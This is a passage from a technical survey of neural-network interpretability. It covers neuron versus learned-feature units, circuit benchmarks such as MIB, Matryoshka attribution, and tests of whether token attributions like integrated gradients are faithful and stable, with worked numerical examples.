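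The case study is weaker evidence about the whole circuit. The researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons by reading their descriptions and picked the multiplier for each group, so other neurons could matter as much. The target is a plain sum of logits, so neurons that raise the logits of many words at once can receive credit. Arora and colleagues say that circuits that cover a behaviour reasonably well still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

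### The case for learned features

The original argument against using neurons as the unit was that many of them respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them nearly orthogonal directions (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

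Two neurons can represent three concepts in superposition, for example with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every concept changes the first neuron's activation, so you can't tell from a high attribution for that neuron which concept mattered. If only one concept is present at a time, an SAE can separate them by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and applying ReLU. The first concept gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0.

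A real SAE learns its directions from data. It computes feature activations f from a layer's activations x and then rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + error

Here g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, b and c are constant vectors, and each d is the direction of one feature. Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits by attributing outputs to such features. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to reproduce an MLP's computation rather than its activations. Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

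All of these methods leave a reconstruction error, whereas using neurons directly does not. If the activations are (3, 4) and the SAE rebuilds them as (2.7, 4.1), the error is (0.3, −0.1). Dropping this error changes the model, but keeping it means including a vector that nobody has explained. Arora and colleagues use a test from Marks and colleagues that adds the error to the circuit as a single unit whenever its score is high enough. That unit can contain thousands of numbers, so comparing circuits by their number of units can make SAE circuits look smaller than they are.

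Learned features aren't always single concepts either. A concept may split into several narrower features, and a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one does so instead. Researchers must also train the dictionaries, and may need new ones as a model changes during training. Features can also look meaningful for the wrong reasons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, attribution and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

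A new dictionary method should therefore have to beat MLP activations ranked with the same attribution method, although these results don't show that neurons are the better unit for every purpose. Arora and colleagues note that the attribution-graph work lacks this comparison, since its neuron baseline selected neurons by activation alone.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved from breaking whole models into interpretable components toward research that can help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

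### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the original argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the early examples of neurons with mixed meanings and now believes that researchers, himself included, misread them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

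On this account, much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that gradually come to respond to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay also attributes some of the mixture to old architectures. With ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in Inception's last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

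The 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. It is also a share of poles, so a neuron with one job on each side would count as clean despite having two jobs. An attribution score should therefore be reported with the sign of the neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues already label their neurons this way.

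*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, simulating an ablated neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

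In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

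That finding is closely relevant to attribution because a neuron's score measures its contribution to an output. But a neuron that contributes one concept at a time need not have one meaning. It could add "John" in one prompt and something unrelated in another. An attribution for one prompt may therefore be easy to interpret even if no single description of the neuron fits every prompt.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons at different depths easier to compare. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts. In *Part 2* of the same work, neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

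The strongest reply so far, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons needed still rose, by a factor of about 20 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. The Goodfire paper reported a share of only 7.8 percent, but it tested a single mixture-of-experts model and left that model's always-active MLP untouched.

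These numbers don't conflict with a circuit of 200 neurons. The agreement circuit explains one difference between two logits, with everything else held at its average. Preserving a model's predictions on ordinary text is a much broader target and takes many more neurons. We therefore can't infer much about how readable the whole model is from a small circuit for one behaviour.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

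Comparisons like the one on subject-verb agreement are hard to generalise when each paper uses its own data. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods on the same 12 combinations of task and model. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include the earlier name task about John and Mary, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions, including school science questions from the ARC dataset.

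MIB's units are coarser than neurons. A method ranks either whole components, meaning attention heads, MLP blocks and the input, or the connections between them. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent to 100 percent of the model, and replaces everything outside each circuit with its value on a contrasting prompt. With k for the proportion kept, it computes two scores:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫₀¹ faithfulness(k) dk

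CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(k)| dk

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better, but the two metrics can give different rankings. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

Arora and colleagues report these CMD scores for Llama 3.1, taking all but RelP's from the original benchmark:

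| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| The same with IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
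| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The largest difference is between scoring components and scoring connections. Using several gradient steps instead of one improved the scoring of components. On average, it didn't improve the scoring of connections, where plain EAP beat both versions of EAP-IG.

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark, which overstates this result. RelP ties with EAP on average, and ARC challenge is the only task where it alone has the lowest score. It has a clear advantage on individual neurons but not on larger units.

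### Learning the ranking

All the methods so far compute scores by a fixed formula and then test the resulting circuits. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the scores so that the circuits do well on the test. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls because each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

Every unit starts with a score of 0. Each training step then does the following:

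1. Pick a circuit size k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of units n.
2. Pick a pair of prompts, the original and a contrasting one.
3. Find the constant c for which the values α_i = sigmoid(s_i + c) add up to k, where s_i is the score of unit i.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, setting each unit to α_i times its computed value plus (1 − α_i) times its value on the contrasting prompt.
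5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, c is about −1.11 and the α values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For k = 2, c is 1.11 and the α values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing k restores every unit more fully but doesn't change their order. After training, the circuit of size k consists of the k units with the highest scores. These units are fully restored, and all the others are fully replaced.

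The first step is closely related to integrated gradients. While all scores are 0, every unit has the same α, equal to k/n, so changing k moves all the units together between the contrasting prompt and the original. Averaging the gradient over random values of k is therefore much like averaging it along the path of integrated gradients. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, in expectation, integrated gradients with the points on the path weighted and the average score subtracted from each unit's score. The subtraction leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, integrated gradients scores of 8 and 4 would become 2 and −2.

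With further training, the method diverges from integrated gradients because high-scoring units stay closer to their original values than low-scoring ones. It therefore takes gradients in a model with a partial circuit in place, which is the state that the circuit test measures. Integrated gradients never takes gradients in such states because it moves all units at the same rate.

Other methods also learn which units to keep, but they control the circuit's size with a penalty and need a new training run for each size. In this paper's experiments, covering all of the benchmark's sizes that way took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution.

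### The score of 5.6

On MIB's official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 for connections across tasks and models, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of task and model, by 45.9 to 343 percent. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so these figures aren't comparable with scores on the public test set.

The score is a CPR, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would get 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits typically produce a logit difference several times larger than the model's own, because they keep units that raise the difference and replace units that lower it, like the miniature circuit that kept neuron A and dropped neuron B. A high CPR is expected, since Matryoshka attribution was trained to maximise the logit difference. It shows that the method finds the units that raise the difference most, but not that its circuits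 reproduce the model's behaviour.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Because a logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. CPR also gives almost all its weight to large circuits. Half of the weight falls on circuits with at least 50 percent of the units, and only 1 percent falls on circuits with at most 1 percent of them. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 because faithfulness climbs from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. The same calculation gives a CMD of 0.75, close to the 0.74 for random order in the table.

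Their alternative, compactness, fixes both problems. For each circuit size, it takes the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the contrasting one. It then averages these shares over the logarithm of the size:

compactness = Σ (log k_{i+1} − log k_i) × ½[acc(k_i) + acc(k_{i+1})] / (log k_last − log k_first)

Here acc(k) is the share for circuits of size k. No circuit can score above 1. On MIB's grid, circuits between 0.1 and 1 percent of the model now account for a third of the total. But compactness ignores partial effects. A unit that lowers the logit difference from 5 to 1 doesn't change which answer has the higher logit, so it doesn't affect the score.

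The learned ranking has a much smaller advantage by this measure. It had the highest CPR for every type of unit tested: MIB's units, MLP neurons, neurons combined with attention heads, and SAE features. On compactness, it beat integrated gradients for some types and was slightly behind for others. It could beat integrated gradients for every type if training picked small circuits more often, but its CPR would be lower. The trade-off was sharper for two other methods that learn which units to keep. When trained for a single circuit size, they had a high CPR but did worse on compactness than even gradient times input.

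Integrated gradients therefore remains competitive for finding a small circuit, and another method's lead on the MIB leaderboard is a poor reason to rule it out. The learned ranking has a clearer advantage in finding the components that most strongly support an answer across circuits of all sizes.

The rankings also help show where gradient methods go wrong. On MIB's components, rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned Matryoshka attribution ranking much more for MLP blocks than for attention heads. Stronger methods, including exact patching and AttnLRP, gave rankings closer to the learned one.

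Some circuits also worked on related tasks. In Llama, the same two attention heads, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, ranked near the top for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. Circuits generally transferred better between tasks with more similar scores. Such transfer is evidence that a ranking reflects something about the model and not only the prompts used to train it.

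Matryoshka attribution learns one score per unit for a whole dataset, so it can't explain why a model got a particular prompt wrong. It also needs paired prompts, and the pairs must line up word by word when the units are neurons at particular positions. To explain a single failure in ordinary text, a user needs a method that scores one prompt at a time, such as RelP or integrated gradients.

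## Testing whether token attributions are faithful

A method that scores one prompt at a time gives every token a number, and those numbers need to be checked against the model. Reading them is a poor check because readers compare them with how a person would judge the text. For example, if a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, an attribution that highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" looks right to a reader, and one that highlights "a" looks wrong. Researchers call an attribution plausible if it matches a human reader's reasons and faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output.

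How well token attributions match the words people consider important may have little to do with how faithful they are. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this on e-SNLI, a dataset in which people had marked the words that show whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how much the top-scoring tokens overlapped with the marked words and how well the same tokens did on a faithfulness test. In three language models, the correlation between the two measures was never larger than 0.04. The samples were big enough that a correlation of 0.14 or more would probably have been detected.

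### Removing tokens

Most tests of faithfulness remove tokens and watch the probability of the model's original answer. Two standard measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(all tokens) − p(top tokens removed)

sufficiency = p(all tokens) − p(only top tokens kept)

Suppose a model gives its predicted output a probability of 0.90 with all tokens, 0.35 without the tokens with the highest attributions and 0.80 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, though some papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better. Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness apply the same idea to hidden units.

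One measure of faithfulness isn't enough because tokens, like hidden units, can compensate for each other. In a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing "superb" may barely change the model's output even if the model relies on it.

Both measures also depend on how many tokens count as "top". A deletion curve avoids this choice by removing tokens a few at a time, highest score first, and plotting the probability at each step. The faster the probability falls, the smaller the area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the tokens back. Walker and Ewetz evaluated CAGE with deletion curves that remove sentences instead of tokens.

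Curves from different prompts start and end at different heights. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, rescales them to run from 1 to 0:

r_k = the smallest value of (f_j − f_K) / (f_0 − f_K) for j = 0, …, k

Here f_k is the likelihood of the model's output after removing k of the K groups of tokens. If f goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the fractions are 1, 0.5, 0.625 and 0. Taking the smallest fraction so far changes 0.625 to 0.5, which hides the fact that removing the second group raised the likelihood. Such increases are expected because the paper orders tokens by the absolute value of their scores, so tokens that lower the output's likelihood can be removed early.

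Deletion curves test only the order of the tokens. Infidelity tests the scores themselves. For many different removals, it compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores predict, often the sum of the removed tokens' scores, and averages the squared errors. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the results are:

| Removed | Actual drop | IG predicts | Squared error | Gradient times input predicts | Squared error |
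|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Average | | | 6 | | 12 |

Integrated gradients scores best with all three removals, but gradient times input gets a perfect score if the test removes only one input at a time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six models, but uses only seven prompts. It warns that results are comparable only when every method is tested with the same kind of removal.

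### The objection from strange text

Keeping only the tokens with the highest attributions in the movie sentence leaves "gorgeous seductive", which is unlike most text a model trains on. If the probability falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may handle fragments badly.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show that the second explanation is a real possibility. They tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Such models usually train with 12 to 15 percent of their tokens masked, but a deletion curve goes up to 100 percent. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model should predict the most common label. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse than that. Missing information can't explain the extra errors, because always predicting the most common label requires no information about the text.

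ROAR, short for "remove and retrain" (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), removes the inputs that the attributions rank as important from the dataset and trains a new model on what is left, so that the model being tested has been trained on inputs with gaps. If accuracy hardly falls, the attribution may be wrong or the data may be redundant. For example, a new model can learn to use "wonderful" once "superb" is gone, even if the original relied on "superb". Recursive ROAR, a later version, reduces this problem by removing a few tokens, recomputing the attributions and removing more.

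Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list three other problems with retraining. It takes a lot of compute. It can leak the correct label, since the pattern of gaps depends on an explanation of that label. It also measures a different model from the one being explained, which seems the most serious problem.

One solution is to fine-tune a single model to accept missing words. Half of each training batch stays intact. In the other half, a random share of each text's words is masked, from 0 to 100 percent. Across 16 datasets, this didn't reduce accuracy on intact text. A statistical test of the model's internal activations generally found nothing unusual about masked inputs, although no such test can prove that an input is familiar to the model.

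They then masked tokens in order of importance, recomputing the scores after each step, and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A positive area means that the method found important tokens better than chance. These are the results for SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences, and bAbI-2, a synthetic reasoning task, with methods that keep the sign of each score:

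| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Searching for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Integrated gradients matched single-token masking on one task and did much worse on the other. Ignoring the sign of the scores cut its SST-2 result from 31.8 to 13.7, which is another reason to sum embedding scores instead of taking their norm. The bottom two methods have an advantage because they compute their scores with the same operation that the test uses. The results also apply only to models that had this training, and RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of generating text.

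Planted shortcuts avoid the question of removal because the experimenter already knows which word matters. An experimenter could add a made-up word to every positive review, train a model on the altered data, and confirm that inserting the word changes the model's answer. A faithful method should then give that word a high score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar report that Bastings and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2022 and found that a method's faithfulness depended on the model and the task. Success on this test is therefore evidence about the method on that model only. The test is also easy, since a single decisive word is simpler to find than evidence spread over a paragraph.

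### Comparing with random deletions

The remaining reply accepts that removal produces strange text and asks whether the attribution does better than chance under the same conditions. Basu and Chakraborty built ICE around this comparison:

1. Keep the 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and remove or replace the rest.
2. Measure how much of the model's original prediction survives.
3. Repeat with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens.
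4. Record the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the attribution beats. About 50 percent is chance.

For step 2, with s for the model's score for its original answer, they compute

retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In the movie example, the full text scores 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. This beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent.

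They also tried filling the gaps with tokens from other examples, after excluding words that give away the label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which is as long as the original but hardly more natural. The score drops to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent.

The main experiment tested attributions from attention weights and from gradients on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English datasets, for 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50 percent. Fourteen of these 18 used gradient attributions, which often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence. Half of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50 percent, which is hard to tell from chance, though Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful". Others failed clearly, such as GPT-2's gradient attributions on e-SNLI, which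 had a win rate of 29.5 percent.

The result sometimes depended on how tokens were removed. For attention in Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with infilling. Switching between the two methods moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55 percent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. But the 44-point gap is an outlier. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate by a median of only 1.7 points. On long movie reviews, infilling usually gave a higher win rate, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more damage than replacing that much of it.

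The wording of the prompt could matter as much. With GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent across five versions of the instruction. A claim that a method is faithful for a given model therefore needs to specify both the prompt and the kind of removal.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two kinds of removal and treating any disagreement between the results as real uncertainty. Their other proposal, comparison with random sets, is more valuable. In 120 further tests, they removed sentences from a model's written reasoning instead of tokens from its prompt, and compared win rates against random sets with raw comprehensiveness. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. On one set of questions, removing almost any of the reasoning would have hurt the answers of a 70-billion-parameter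 Llama model, so comprehensiveness was 0.95 even though the win rate was 19 percent.

Comparing against random sets of tokens doesn't fully control for how unusual the altered inputs are. An attribution that favours content words leaves a different kind of fragment from random selection, and the model may handle one kind better than the other.

### Randomizing the model's weights

A cruder check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, changes the model instead of the text. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or one layer after another starting from the output, then recomputes the attributions and compares them with the originals, for example by rank correlation. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect anything the model learned. Some popular methods for images failed this check because they mostly highlighted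 the edges in a photo, which don't depend on the weights.

Passing the weight-randomization test shows that the scores depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Reversing the sign of every score doesn't change the correlation between the trained and randomized models' scores, so a method that ranked all the tokens backwards would pass as easily as a correct one.

A high correlation can mislead as well, because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the distance from the baseline, and that distance can stay the same when the weights change. Suppose two features differ from their baselines by 10 and 1. In the trained model, their average gradients are 1 and 2, so their scores are 10 and 2. In the randomized model, their average gradients are −0.5 and 0.8, so their scores are −5 and 0.8. Ranking the features by absolute score gives the same order in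 both models, even though the gradients are quite different. Ranking them by signed score shows that the order has reversed.

The check is still worth running as a minimum, given Méloux and colleagues' warning about networks with random weights.

### Where integrated gradients ranks

Jantsch and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their three tasks were completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging movie reviews (IMDb). They replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer, then did the reverse, zeroing everything except the top tokens. The total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better:

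| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average of layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
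| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

(DePass splits each hidden state into contributions and carries them forward through the network. Rollout and information flow routes trace how information moves between tokens.)

Integrated gradients ranks fifth on facts, third on passages and fourth on reviews. It clearly beats the two simpler gradient methods on all three, so the extra passes through the model bring some benefit. But average attention, which needs no backward pass, beats it every time. The researchers developed the winning method themselves, and their use of zeroed embeddings is open to the objection about strange text.

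The ranking varies more between models than between tasks. On passages, the total for integrated gradients is 61.6 in Llama 3.1 but only 8.6 in Qwen3-4B, where it ranks seventh of the nine methods. On facts, it ranks second in Mistral 7B, with 28.4. It ranks fourth in Qwen2.5-32B, but its total of 9.1 is slightly below the 9.8 for random scores.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a popular test can favour a method merely for giving large scores. The test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, which lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this version).

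Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen for each method so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 37 percent of the words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53 percent and leave the order unchanged. They repeat the test with target shares from 5 to 95 percent and measure the area under the resulting curve.

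After this correction, no method had the best sufficiency in every model. In Llama-3.1-70B, integrated gradients ranked third of eight on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness, where it scored 0.366 and random attributions scored 0.377. Huang and Chan used only 16 integration steps, so numerical error may explain part of this result. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models they tested. However, they chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its results on the same measures.

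They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion curves on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how often the model's answer flips:

| Dataset | Deletion, IG | Deletion, random | Insertion, IG | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| SST-2 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.114 | 0.209 |

Higher scores are better for deletion and lower scores are better for insertion. On both sets of movie reviews, integrated gradients is slightly worse than random at choosing tokens to delete and clearly better than random at choosing tokens to restore. Redundancy could explain this, because a few strong words may be enough to produce the answer without being necessary for it.

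Basu and Chakraborty ran integrated gradients only on BERT because it needed too much memory for their tests on large models. It ranked second of four methods on SST-2 and last on IMDb at keeping the prediction intact. They describe its results on models like BERT as strong, but the share of examples on which it beat random sets of tokens by a statistically significant margin was 0 percent on all five datasets.

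Integrated gradients therefore usually ranks in the middle of attribution methods on current language models. It tends to beat plain gradients, but the same method can place second or seventh depending on the model, so a general ranking is a poor guide to a particular case. Someone who needs to rely on token scores should test them on their own model and task, with random sets of tokens for comparison.

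### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn faithfulness into two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. In the x₁·x₂ table above, integrated gradients is off by 3 for each single removal, so it fails for any tolerance below 3. The second condition, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model's training covered. Infidelity measures agreement directly, while the objection about strange text concerns validity.

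These definitions support an argument for building attribution into training. A standard language model learns to predict text, but this doesn't teach it to respond sensibly to a missing word. Attribution methods applied after training have to assume that it does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues therefore trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens at masking rates from 0 to 100 percent. Its mask token comes to mean "no information here", and they use its embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients.

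Steerling-8B, which is built with such constraints, came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. This suggests that the loss of performance people usually worry about with these constraints is tolerable at that scale, though the models also differ in their data and design.

Training a model with masks makes replacing a token with a mask a valid intervention. It helps integrated gradients less, because the model is trained on the mask and token embeddings at the two ends of the path but not on the blends between them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues incorrectly describe the path as made of states the model was trained on.

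Mask training also doesn't guarantee that a token's score matches the effect of masking it. If all the tokens move away from the mask together, interactions between them can still make the two differ, as they do for x₁·x₂.

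## Testing whether attributions are stable

An attribution that predicts interventions well on one prompt can still look quite different after a change that seems irrelevant, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Someone who plans to rely on the scores can test several such changes:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| More integration steps | Double the steps and compare the top-ranked tokens |
| A synonym or paraphrase | Reword the prompt, check that the target has barely moved, and attribute again |
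| Another training seed | Train several models that differ only in the seed, and compare scores on prompts where they agree |
| Another sample of prompts | Redraw the prompts many times and compare the circuits |
| Another reasonable method | Keep the target and baseline fixed, and compare methods that estimate the same quantity |

Adding integration steps doesn't affect the model, so if the scores change, the earlier ones contained numerical error. A new wording, seed or sample can change what the model computes, in which case the scores should change too.

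### Measuring the change

Suppose a user attributes a model's verdict on "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" twice, under slightly different conditions:

| Token | Score, run 1 | Rank | Score, run 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| seductive | 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| witty | 0.6 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| movie | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| a | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. With n tokens, and d for the difference between a token's two ranks, it is

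1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that the two runs have in common. For k = 3, the runs share "gorgeous" and "witty", so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. It also works for lists of different lengths, so researchers often use it for circuits.

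Two random lists of k items out of n overlap by k/n on average. For three tokens out of five, that is 0.6, so an overlap of 0.67 is only slightly above chance. For circuits of 300 connections out of GPT-2 Small's 32,491, the chance level is below 0.01. Rank correlation has a different weakness on long prompts, where hundreds of tokens with scores near zero can dominate the result even though their order is arbitrary. It makes sense to report both overlap and rank correlation.

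### Numerical error and sudden jumps

Too few integration steps can change a ranking even when the total is nearly correct. For F = x₁² + 1.05x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact scores are 1 for x₁ and 1.05 for x₂. Ten equally spaced steps ending at the input give 1.1 and 1.05, which wrongly ranks x₁ first, while 50 steps give 1.02 and 1.05, the correct order. The ten-step total is off by less than 5 percent, so a quick check of the convergence delta might miss the error.

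Exact scores can be unstable too. Lundstrom and colleagues asked when a small change in the input can cause only a small change in integrated gradients. The formal version of this property is Lipschitz continuity, under which the scores never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. They prove that the score of feature i has this property if the model's gradient does, and that the multiple is at most

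M + ½wL

where M is the largest size of the gradient for feature i, w is the width of that feature's range, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. For x₁·x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 3, the bound for x₁ is 3 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 4. With a zero baseline the score is x₁x₂/2, which never changes faster than about 1.8 times the distance moved, so the bound is loose.

ReLUs break the guarantee because their gradient jumps. The proof uses a function equal to |x₁ − x₂|, with a zero baseline:

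| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

The two inputs are almost the same and the outputs are identical, but both scores change sign. The function has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, and the path to each input stays on one side of it. Moving the input across the kink therefore reverses the gradient everywhere on the path. A kink that crosses the path changes the scores less, because moving the input only shifts the crossing point.

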